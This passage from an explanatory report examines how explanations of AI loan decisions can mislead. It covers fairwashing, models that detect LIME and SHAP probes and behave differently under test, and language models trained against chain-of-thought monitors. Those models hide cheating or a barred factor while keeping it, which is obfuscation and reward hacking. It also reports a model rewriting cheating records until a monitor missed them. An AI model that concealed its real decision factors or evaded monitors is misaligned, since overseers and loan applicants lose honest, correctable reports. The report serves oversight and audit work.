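With broad authority, the two models in the study, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, each spoiled 85 of 96 correct proposals. With the gate, they spoiled none and turned at least as many faulty proposals into the best option. Part of this follows from the design, since a reviewer can't truthfully show that a correct proposal breaks the limit. The experiment measured how much damage the gate would prevent, which was a lot with these reviewers.

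The gate also blocks useful changes. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, some proposals met every requirement but weren't the best available. With broad authority, Qwen found the best option in 51% of these cases and Mistral in 87.5%. The gate allowed none of these improvements. So an organisation needs to know how often its first model is right, breaks a rule, or follows the rules but misses the best option before it decides how much power to give a reviewer.

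Telling reviewers that they may leave a proposal alone didn't solve the problem. Ali added explicit choices to keep the proposal, replace it or refer it upward. In this test, Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced every correct proposal. Neither model referred any case upward in 288 reviews. These are small models working with tidy tables from which a program can compute the right answer, so the results are weak evidence of how a human reviewer or a leading commercial model would behave.

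A gate suits refusal letters well. It would let the car lender's employee replace a reason only if he could show from the computed contributions that the draft was wrong and his substitute was right. He could still correct the draft that blamed the applicant's occupation, which the model never saw, but he couldn't replace the postcode as a reason.

However, the gate's effectiveness depends on what he has to prove. If it only required evidence that the draft reason was missing from the approved list and that the new one was on it, he could prove both about the postcode and card utilisation, and the gate would let the false letter through. Ali warns more generally that a gate with an incomplete rule can protect the wrong objective very reliably.

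### Explanations chosen to mislead

The reviewers in these experiments made honest mistakes. A company with something to hide can look for an explanation that will pass.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave the practice its name and showed how to automate it. They imagined a company whose unfair model has drawn a complaint from a group of people, and which must show them how the model decides. Their program searches for short lists of if-then rules that mostly reproduce the model's decisions while looking fairer than the model does. It prefers lists that score low on:

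(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give different results. Unfairness is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often they get the favourable result. Length is the number of rules. β sets the weight of unfairness, and λ sets the weight of length. The company can choose the most convenient list of rules from dozens of candidates.

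The researchers tried this on a model that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people the company owed an explanation, the model's predictions had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best rule list matched the model's predictions for 91% of these people but had a gap of less than 6 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most influential input to the model but the least influential input to the rule list.

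Explaining one decision at a time was even easier. For each of 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable result, the program found rules that gave the same result and showed no gender gap among people similar to her. These explanations would all have passed a check that tested only whether they matched the decision.

Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that the misleading rules fitted slightly less well for people outside the group that had complained, which offered some hope of detecting them. Their follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), largely removed that hope. It found that misleading explanations matched the model about as well for new people as for the original group, and often carried over to other models.

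On the criminal reoffending data, the models had a racial gap of between 24 and 28 points, and explanations that halved it still agreed with the models in more than 81% of cases. Another of the four datasets covered 29,986 credit card users in Taiwan. Explanations that cut the apparent unfairness there by at least half still agreed with the models in more than 90% of cases, but this is weaker evidence because the models had a gap of only two or three points between men and women to hide.

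An investigator can compare how well the explanation matches the model for each group. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, a large difference may be a sign of fairwashing, but any simplified explanation will fit some groups better than others. The paper adds that, in general, nobody can completely rule out fairwashing.

A company can also leave the explanation method alone and build a model that deceives it. SHAP and LIME work by feeding the model altered inputs, and many of these look unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to recognise such inputs and then combined two decision rules:

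- if the input looks like a real person, use the discriminatory rule
- if it looks like a test, use a harmless rule

One of Slack and colleagues' experiments used data on 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory rule was based only on gender, while the harmless one was based on loan payments as a share of income. They report that, across their datasets, neither method flagged the protected characteristic as important for any of the people they tested.

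A lender's own counterfactual tests could fail in the same way if its scoring model came from a dishonest supplier. Nair and colleagues warned, for other reasons, that such tests can produce applicants unlike anyone in the data. The supplier could train a detector to spot these applicants and switch off the discrimination for them. The model would still have to discriminate on real applications, so an investigator could find the pattern by comparing the outcomes of similar real people, much as the CFPB did at Citibank without relying on the bank's stated reasons.

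Researchers have had some success at detecting this trick. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and scored the explanations with a new measure, AXE. Correct explanations always scored higher on average than manipulated ones. This result covers one known attack, and a company that knew about AXE might design a different one.

### When the two sides want different things

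*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that better methods won't fix this, because the problem is who provides the explanation. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available. But a bank that has refused a loan gains from an explanation that is hard to contest, whether or not it is informative, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal.

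The second step of the argument is that the bank has many explanations to choose from. Explanation methods depend on settings that have no single correct value, so the bank can pick the result that suits it without saying anything demonstrably false. Sudjianto and Burakov's later experiment supports this step, because changing the comparison group often changed the leading reason.

Bordt and colleagues also doubt that outside testing can make explanations useful. At best, an examiner may be able to confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with fuller access to the model can test its decisions directly and doesn't need the explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society is unwilling to give companies this much discretion, it should forbid opaque models for such decisions and require models that people can understand directly.

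This argument is persuasive about an applicant who has only the letter, but less persuasive about lending as a whole. The law can take away much of the bank's freedom by fixing the comparison group and the method in advance. The bank also has some incentive to be accurate, because it risks penalties if it gives false reasons. And an explanation that an examiner doesn't need may be an applicant's only way to learn which entry in his file to dispute. Still, the argument is a good reason to give little weight to a lender's own assurance that its explanations passed a check, unless somebody else can rerun the check.

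The bank's employee did not want to deceive anyone, so her case falls between the two situations Bordt and colleagues describe. But she chose from a list the bank had written, and the bank had an interest in what was on it. An organisation can end up with convenient explanations in this way without anyone deciding to mislead.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Language models can produce misleading explanations even when the company behind them is honest. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models inputs containing a cue that pointed to an answer. The models' reasoning often left out the cue even when it had led them to their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning could still omit such influences, such as hints in the prompt.

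More recent measurements, including those by Hao and colleagues and in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, support the same conclusion. The results depend heavily on the model and the kind of influence, so they don't give a general estimate of how often reasoning is incomplete.

Checks on the text are weak at catching omissions. The membership test checks for factors that shouldn't be in an explanation, and the direction test checks for factors with the wrong sign. The coverage test checks for missing factors, but it needs a list of computed contributions, which a lender using a language model usually doesn't have. A reviewer can judge whether the written reasoning supports the decision, but reasoning can do so even when it omits the real influence.

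*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman et al., 2026) describes a loan model that used applicants' finances to justify its decisions in its written reasoning, although a different rule had determined its decisions.

A lender can use counterfactual tests to look for influences that the written reasoning omits, but it has to suspect the right input first. One that tests for gender and ethnicity could miss the effect of an applicant's formal tone, and the written reasoning might give it no reason to test for that.

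## What happens when models are trained to pass the check?

The overseers discussed so far have edited a model's output without changing the model. A lender that has collected thousands of repaired letters may train the model on them so that its drafts pass the check without repair. If the same model decides on applications, the training can change its decisions as well as its wording.

Developers can build a check into training by giving the model corrected outputs to imitate or by using *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the result of the check becomes a score, called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With either method, the training program normally receives only the text of the reasons and has no information about what produced the decision.

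### Corrected outputs as examples

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used corrected answers to make an Anthropic model less harmful. They began with prompts designed to draw out bad answers. In one, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then asked the model to criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it. In the rewrite, the model calls getting into the wifi an invasion of privacy and advises against it. After several rounds with different principles, the researchers trained a model on the original prompts paired with the final rewrites. Later, they had a model compare pairs of answers against the principles and used its choices as the basis for a reward.

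The method suits this purpose because the answer was at fault. Once the model stops recommending the app, the developers have what they wanted. The reasons in a refusal letter are different because they are supposed to describe a separate decision. Bai and colleagues warned of a related danger, that automated supervision means automating "(and quite possibly obscuring)" decision making. They hoped that having models reason in writing would make the models' decisions easier to follow.

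Suppose the car lender replaced its scoring model with a language model and trained it on the 100 repaired refusals and some approvals. On average, the repaired letters are better examples than the drafts. But in 15 of them, the lender refused the application because of a barred factor, such as postcode, and the letter gives a different reason. A model that imitates these examples could learn to refuse the same people and cite their card utilisation, even though nobody asked it to hide anything. If the lender had sent those 15 cases back for a new decision, the model would have learned from the new decisions instead.

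### Check results as rewards

An invented example shows where the trouble comes from when a model is trained with rewards. Suppose the model earns an average of 0.80 points per application for predicting repayment if it uses postcodes, and 0.75 if it doesn't. The lender deducts 0.20 whenever the stated reasons mention a postcode.

| What the model does | Prediction reward | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
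| Uses the postcode and says so | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Ignores the postcode | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Uses the postcode and gives other reasons | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The model that uses the postcode and hides it gets the highest total. A deduction of 0.50 wouldn't help, because it would lower only the total in the first row. The lender could change the order by running a counterfactual test and making the deduction whenever a different postcode would have changed the decision. In the simplest case, the deduction then applies to both kinds of postcode use, so ignoring the postcode gives the highest total.

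Training doesn't always find the behaviour with the highest reward. A model may stop using postcodes early in training and settle at a reward of 0.75. The arithmetic shows only which behaviour the reward favours.

Max Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) studied when developers can safely reward a model for how its reasoning reads. According to Zhou and Tao's *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), Kaufmann's group distinguished rewards on reasoning that are aligned with the reward for the outcome, orthogonal to it or in conflict with it. In lending, a reward for correctly calculating an applicant's debt-to-income ratio would probably be aligned, since the right ratio helps the model predict repayment. A reward for calling a factor by its standard name would be orthogonal, because the name doesn't affect the prediction. The deduction for mentioning postcodes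 is in conflict, because using postcodes improves the model's predictions but mentioning them loses it points. Kaufmann's group found that when rewards conflict, a model can stop discussing unwanted behaviour but continue it.

A reason-code check can belong to more than one of these groups. It mostly rewards standard wording and does little harm when an applicant's main factors are all on the list, but it conflicts with the prediction reward when the applicant's postcode decided the case. A lender whose model has a fixed set of inputs can look for such conflicts before training by comparing the inputs with the list. This is harder with a language model that reads whole applications, since it can pick up on details that nobody thought of as inputs.

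### Penalising suspicious reasoning

Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a language model against a *monitor*, a program or second model that scores outputs or reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The usual arrangement subtracts the monitor's score from the reward:

training reward = task reward − α × suspicion score

The number α sets how heavily suspicion counts.

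Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known result of this kind in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They put a monitor of the model's chain of thought into the reward. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, the penalty can remove the visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself. This is *obfuscation*, in which a trained model loses the visible signs of a behaviour while the behaviour continues. A developer who looks only at the monitor can't distinguish obfuscation from a real improvement.

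Training also changes how good a model is at its task, and that alone could make its reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2025) therefore controlled for accuracy when they compared training incentives, and found that rewarding models for working against the monitor still made them harder to monitor.

Zhou and Tao asked how much a developer can learn from a monitor's score once training has finished. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write short programs. Each problem had one visible test, which determined the task reward, and further hidden tests. They counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

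Zhou and Tao tested each monitor on 256 earlier outputs, half of them cheating, before using it in training. Three monitors did reasonably well, scoring 0.73 to 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fourth, a language model that read the problem, the reasoning and the program, scored 0.505 and was not used in training. Of the three remaining monitors, two were closely related and rated the reasoning, while the third used the model's internal activity. Zhou and Tao trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the element of chance in the model's outputs.

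| Monitor used in training | Its median score afterwards | Share of outputs that cheated in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor A | 0 in all three runs | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% |
| Reasoning monitor B | 0 in all three runs | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% |
| Internal-activity monitor | Practically 0 in all three runs | 95.3%, 96.1%, 96.9% |
| None | Not applicable | 98.4% (one run) |

With the reasoning monitors, models with the same median score of zero cheated in 9.4% to 93.8% of their outputs. Average scores were no more reliable. Among the three models trained against monitor B, the one that cheated most had the lowest (least suspicious) average. Only the hidden tests distinguished the runs. In the three runs with less cheating, 70% to 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the others.

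The internal-activity monitor failed for a more ordinary reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it at one point in the model's output, but the training program read it at another, where its score was practically zero from the first recorded step. Training therefore had almost nothing to penalise, and all three models ended up cheating nearly all the time. A lender could make the same mistake by validating a check on full explanations, then running it on the short list of reason codes taken from them.

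Three runs per monitor show that both outcomes occur, but not how often. The penalty compared each output only with others for the same problem, which made a score near zero easy to reach, and the training settings did little to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Zhou and Tao cite Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found that honest behaviour appeared when they combined a stronger penalty with a tighter limit on how far the model could drift. So training against a monitor can succeed, but a developer, or a lender that trains on its list check, needs some other test to find out whether it has.

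### Rewards for explanations

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied a problem closer to the refusal letter, in which a model should not use a certain piece of information and has to explain its answer. They used two tasks:

- *Algebra*: the model answers multiple-choice problems. The prompt includes a worked solution to the very problem it has to solve, with an instruction not to use it.
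- *Gender*: the model chooses between a male and a female pronoun in a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker. The prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about jobs.

A *reward model*, which scores text in place of a human judge, rated the answers and explanations. It received only the prompt and the text. On the algebra problems, it gave correct answers high scores, but lower ones if the explanation mentioned using the solution. A model could therefore score highest by using the solution without mentioning it, as in the bottom row of the postcode table.

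The researchers first used the reward model without any training, by having the language model write 16 responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Accuracy on the algebra problems rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. A lender that asks for new reasons until some pass is selecting in a similar way.

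They then used the scores to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring of ten responses to each prompt over the lowest-scoring. They measured faithfulness with a counterfactual test, in which they swapped in a solution to an unrelated problem or replaced the job with a neutral word such as "person." They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer followed the forbidden information, stopped following it after the swap, and included no acknowledgment of it.

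In the gender task, 13.7% of explanations were unfaithful before training. Training with the larger of two reward models raised this to 20.8%, while training with the smaller one left it almost unchanged at 13.2%. In the algebra task, the rate rose slightly with both, from 24.8% to 27.2% with the larger and 25.7% with the smaller. These figures use the model's single most likely response. When Ferreira and colleagues instead took the majority answer from 16 responses, the larger reward model raised the gender figure from 14.1% to 25.0%, while the smaller one lowered it to 9.8%. The harm therefore depends a good deal on which responses the reward model scores highly.

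In one case in the same study, training made explanations more faithful. During training, Ferreira and colleagues ran the counterfactual test on each response. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the reward model's input stating that the response had used the solutions or a stereotype. With the larger reward model, unfaithful explanations in the gender task fell from 20.8% to 10.7% or 12.3%, depending on the exact rule for adding the sentence. Both are below the 13.7% measured before any training. In the algebra task, only one of the rules brought an improvement, which was modest.

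Part of the gain came from models relying less on stereotypes rather than explaining themselves more frankly. A lender that wants its model to stop using postcodes would still welcome that change. The added sentence is also an overseer's edit, but it is based on a test of the decision, whereas the bank employee had only the text and a list.

Ferreira and colleagues tested only two controlled tasks. They say that suitable altered inputs are hard to construct when the forbidden information is subtle. They also discuss a parallel proposal by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2025) to train models to acknowledge such cues before reward training starts. They think later training without a check on faithfulness could undo this.

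### Grading only the output

Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that training on outputs alone can also obfuscate a model's reasoning, and that the effect can spread to tasks the model never trained on. A developer may therefore not avoid the problem by grading only the decision and the final letter, even though this doesn't directly reward the chain of thought for looking good.

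One possible explanation is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns in one can carry over to the other. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026; "CoT" stands for chain of thought), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, suggests, explicitly as a guess, that this has happened to Anthropic's models. He thinks that they don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, and that they sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where training can penalise it.

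If a lender penalises a model for writing "postcode" in letters, the word may also disappear from the model's internal reasoning, where an auditor might have looked for it. Grading only the outputs is probably still safer than grading the reasoning directly, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

### Training the visibility back

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to reverse the damage. They wanted the reasoning to carry as much information as possible about the output that follows it. For each prompt, their program samples several chains of thought, each with its output, and computes a reward for each pair:

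reward = [log P(output given its own reasoning) − log(average P(output) over all the sampled reasoning)] ÷ length of the output

P is the probability that the model assigns to the output. Suppose the program samples four chains of thought about a loan, and one ends in a refusal with a particular explanation. If the model gives that output a probability of 0.8 after the chain that produced it and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35. The reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after every chain, the reward is zero, because the reasoning makes no difference to what the model writes.

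The method focuses on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow from given reasoning, so the model can't easily raise its score by giving ordinary words private meanings. Training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular one to learn to evade.

Anwar and colleagues tested it on two models that had learned to hide misbehaviour. One answered customers' questions about products and often denied defects. The other wrote programs and cheated on tests.

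| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support: denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support: disclosed the defect | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| Customer support: deceptive answers that a monitor detected | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Coding: cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: wrote a program that passed the hidden tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding: cheating that a monitor detected | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |

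The coding model is a better guide than the customer-support model to what happens after training to pass a check, because only the coding model had trained against a monitor. The customer-support figures are impressive, but that model had learned concealment from invented documents, some of which described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if its reasoning gave it away. Even after the recovery training, the monitor missed more than 60% of the coding model's cheating. Dropping the penalty on changed outputs raised detection to 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%.

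Anwar and colleagues attribute the coding model's gain in working programs mainly to *replacement*, where the model moves to different reasoning and different behaviour. They distinguish this from *revelation*, where the model keeps its behaviour and its reasoning starts to show it. Replacement improved the programs, but a lender whose model changed this way would have to validate it again, because it may refuse loans to different people.

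The method also rewards reasoning that predicts the model's decision, which is a weaker property than faithfulness, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. Reasoning that ends with "high obligations, so refuse" predicts a refusal very well, even if the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor. A lender could use such training to make a model's decisions easier to predict from its reasoning, but would still need counterfactual tests to find out whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

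Ordinary training for efficiency can also make a model's reasoning less visible. When Anwar and colleagues trained the large open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, a judge's average score for how complete and readable its reasoning was on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The share of chains of thought containing at least one passage that measurably affected the answer rose only from 37% to 42%, which is within the margin of error.

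### Reasoning graded by accident

OpenAI's March 2026 post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, by Korbak, Carroll and colleagues, reports that models were still poor at shaping their reasoning on request. It warns that direct training pressure on the reasoning could make it less useful to monitors, and restates OpenAI's commitment not to train directly on the chains of thought of its most advanced models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that they applied some of that pressure by mistake.

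Anthropic reported in an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer's graphical interface, doing office work and answering some science and technical questions. In some episodes the reasoning reached preference models, which score the quality of responses. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

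Anthropic's update also reports an experiment that resembles repair. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught, to make the cheating less noticeable. After a single attempt, the monitor still flagged every type of cheating often enough for Anthropic to class it as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the types fell below that level. Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor and considers the version with repeated attempts unrealistically hostile. But the difference between the two results shows how much less a monitor can catch when the rewriter keeps getting its feedback.

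Redwood Research counts three such incidents at Anthropic. In an earlier one, a different error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had apparently not decided whether to avoid training on the reasoning.

Redwood argues that reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error. The arithmetic supports this, since the chance that 100 random episodes include no affected ones is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of outputs and checking whether the reward changes. This counterfactual test examines the grader rather than the model, and a lender could use it to check what its own training rewards depend on.

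OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that models grading outputs during training had also been able to read the reasoning. It had by then built a system that searches past training runs for this kind of mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mistake affected 1.5% of training outputs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence ("RL" is reinforcement learning). OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and its overall measure of how well monitors could read the model stayed fairly steady. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it repeated the training and found the measure unaffected.

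The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected outputs, and the grader marked down only those, the pressure would fall on 1.5% × 0.1% of all outputs, or 15 in a million. The model could learn to stop mentioning the subject while its average score stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that something like this happened.

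*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists a further section on reasoning exposed to grading. According to a news item on the brokerage Webull's site, Anthropic estimated that this affected at least 2.7% of episodes for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and planned controls to bring the share below 0.1%.

The effects can also pass from one model to the next, because developers train new models partly on the outputs of old ones. Redwood's reviewer thinks this and the spillover from grading outputs are plausibly a larger problem than the accidents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. It also reported that better base models and some design changes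 improve what a model can do without writing any reasoning. Both measures are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but the OpenAI researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

### From code to credit

These experiments trained models on programs, algebra problems, pronouns and questions about faulty products, so a lender can't assume that the same rates apply to its own model. Most of the models were small, and the researchers designed the tasks so that the model would gain from misbehaving. The incentive does carry over, but only if the same model makes the decision and writes the reasons, the check affects its training, and some factor that the check bars helps the model earn the rest of its reward.

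Many lenders don't meet the first condition, because a scoring model decides and a language model only writes the letter. Training the writer to pass a check can make the letters less accurate, but it can't change the score or the contributions that the lender computes from it. For example, Pan and colleagues trained a small model to advise students, and some of its paragraphs passed the check but led with a different factor from the original model's. These lenders can still find such discrepancies by comparing the letters with the computed contributions.

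A language model that reads applications and decides on them is closer to the coding experiments. The nearest parallel is the gender task, which involves a forbidden influence, a stated explanation and a judge that sees only the text. Its results were mixed. Training with one reward model made explanations clearly less faithful, while training with another made little difference or even improved them. A lender should therefore test for this harm without assuming it will occur.

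Lending also has no exact equivalent of the hidden tests that exposed the cheating programs, because a loan refusal can be sound or unsound for many reasons, whereas a program either works on a new input or doesn't. The closest substitute is a counterfactual test on a sample of applications, as long as that test isn't used in training.

The amount of training also matters, though nobody has established how much does damage. OpenAI ran several experiments in which penalties on the reasoning did not change the properties it was measuring. Redwood's reviewer found this convincing for those properties but thought that others, such as rare admissions, might change at a different speed. A lender that trains on a few hundred repaired letters may see no effect, and one that only edits letters by hand puts no training pressure on its model.

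Anthropic argues that if a model's reasoning leaves something out, the model probably isn't doing complicated step-by-step thinking about it, because such thinking benefits from being written down. That limits how well a model could carry out an elaborate plan in secret. It is less reassuring for credit decisions, because a model can count a postcode against an applicant without an elaborate plan or any mention of postcodes.

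## What must be kept for the real decision to stay visible?

A record has *integrity* if nobody has altered it since its author saved it, but it can still be unfaithful. Software can easily confirm integrity, so a lender may be tempted to treat it as proof that its records are sound.

### A tamper-evident log of the wrong reason

Developers usually protect a log with *hashes*. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and any change to the text gives a different code. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes a small open-source library that chains the entries of a log together:

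hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, position n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the standard function SHA-256. If someone changes entry 40 later, its hash no longer matches its content, and replacing the hash breaks the link to entry 41. Nakrani ran 2,000 trials in which a program edited, moved, deleted or inserted an entry. Verification detected the change every time, as it should by design. Someone who controls the storage could still change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. To expose that, the lender would have to deposit the latest hash with an outsider, such as a timestamping service, which AuditWeave leaves for future work.

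Suppose the car lender installs this log, and its first entry about the woman's refusal is the letter the employee saved, which gives her card utilisation and short credit history as the reasons. The entry will pass verification for as long as the lender keeps the file, even though those reasons are wrong. Nakrani assumes that people and programs record events honestly, and the library doesn't check whether an entry is true.

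AuditWeave also records where a conclusion came from. Each entry has one of six types (source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision or attestation) and links to the entries it depends on, so a reviewer can trace the refusal back to the application. But the library has no type for an edit that replaces a reason, and the reviewer will reach the draft only if the lender's program linked the letter to the draft.

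In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) says a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about particular events only if it labels the events in legally relevant terms and shows how they relate to each other. For example, a log that shows only who saved which file, and when, isn't enough to answer whether an employee replaced the stated reason after the model had refused the applicant. The log must also identify the draft reason, the decision and the final reason, and show which replaced which.

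Janssen's condition deliberately leaves out whether an explanation is right, and a record that meets it can still be incomplete or false. Janssen planned to test the condition by giving three panels of experts records with different amounts of detail, but had reported no results by July 2026.

### An entry for one edited refusal

The table below is a minimal entry for the car-loan applicant, in the version of the case where the employee kept the refusal and replaced the postcode. The whole case is invented, including the version numbers and staff number.

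| What to keep | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Her application and credit data, as the model received them |
| Model version and settings | Version 7, cutoff 0.8, reference applicant 3 |
| Draft decision and reasons | Refuse: postcode |
| Computed contributions | Postcode +1.2, card utilisation +0.5, short credit history +0.3, income −0.2, total 1.8 |
| Check that failed | Approved-reasons list, version 12: postcode is not on it |
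| Edit | Deleted "postcode", added "high card utilisation" and "short credit history" |
| Author and grounds | Employee 214, who can't approve loans: "reason not on list" |
| Decision made again? | No |
| Notice sent | Refusal letter citing card utilisation and short credit history |

An auditor can see from this entry that the letter left out the largest factor. Without the contributions, the auditor would know only that the model and the employee gave different reasons.

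The record should also state which reference applicant the lender used. Sudjianto and Burakov found that changing the reference applicant can change the leading reason, so nobody can reproduce the contributions without this information. The record should show that the employee had no authority to refuse her himself, which rules out the claim that he did so because of her card debt. It should also identify the version of the list, to show whether he could have given the real reason and still passed the check.

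If the lender had sent the case back, it would have kept the first entry and added a second with a score of 0.6 and an approval. Overwriting the first entry would remove the evidence that the model uses postcodes.

The lender's software should save the draft as soon as the model produces it, somewhere the employee can't change it. If the employee fills in the "draft" field afterwards, the lender has only his account of what he edited.

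When a language model makes the decision itself, the lender has no computed contributions to save. The lender can keep the full prompt, the exact model version and settings, and any written reasoning as it was before any edits. It should also run its counterfactual tests when the decision is made and save the results, because a lender that rents a model from a developer may not be able to use the same version a year later.

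### What recent designs record

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that covers a model from its training data to its daily use. Small programs add an entry whenever something relevant happens, such as a training run or a change of settings. Each entry gives the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Staff also log approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal compliance statements, with their reasons for each.

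In one of the paper's examples, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. With the log, investigators could find out which version of the assistant was running, what instructions it had and who had approved it. They would still have to interview staff and study other records to learn why it gave that advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a log like theirs shows the order of events but not that one event caused another.

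The design is better suited to recording changes to a model than edits to a letter. For individual requests, the sample software stores hashes of the request and the response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. If the lender's program computes the response hash after a repair, the log will match the final letter and contain no sign of the draft. However, the design allows an industry to require extra kinds of entry, so lenders could require one for every changed reason, with the same details as for a waiver.

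Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, starts from the observation that a system can take the right action and keep a bad account of it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of *provenance*, or recorded origin:

- *Decision provenance* identifies the rules and facts that governed a decision, as opposed to those the model merely looked up.
- *Execution provenance* connects each task to evidence that somebody completed it.
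- *Change provenance* shows which earlier work depended on a rule or fact that has since changed.

Salas built a system called MATRIX to keep all three and compared it with ordinary workflows, mostly using Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

| Test | Ordinary workflow | With MATRIX |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an action under company policy (15 runs) | 15 right, but 6 cited documents that didn't govern the case | 15 right, with such citations in none or 2, depending on the version |
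| Set up a new supplier when one task lacks valid evidence (3 runs) | Declared the work complete every time | Kept the task open every time |
| The same, with a chance to supply the evidence (3 runs) | Declared the work complete without it every time | Closed the case after valid evidence arrived, and kept the failed attempt |
| Update finished work after a privacy rule changes (3 runs) | Brought everything up to date by redoing 18 tasks | Brought everything up to date by redoing 3 |

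In the first and last tests, anyone who looked only at the outcome would have judged the two approaches equal. Salas wrote the scenarios, and most runs repeat the same few, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how much it would help a real organisation.

In another test, the model's plan left out a required reference to a fact in all three runs. MATRIX rejected the plan, told the model what was missing and accepted the corrected version before any work began. The log is append-only, so corrections don't overwrite earlier entries. But the model added the reference in response to the rejection, so it is weak evidence that the model relied on that fact. Asking a model for new reasons until they pass creates the same problem.

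Salas also reports that a MATRIX rule for detecting files without the required kinds of document worked on Salas's own cases but failed on new ones. When AI agents working separately from the rule's author assembled 30 new files, the rule stopped all 23 incomplete files but also all 7 complete ones. A list of approved reasons could fail in a similar way by rejecting true reasons that its authors hadn't foreseen, which would send more drafts to repair even though they were accurate.

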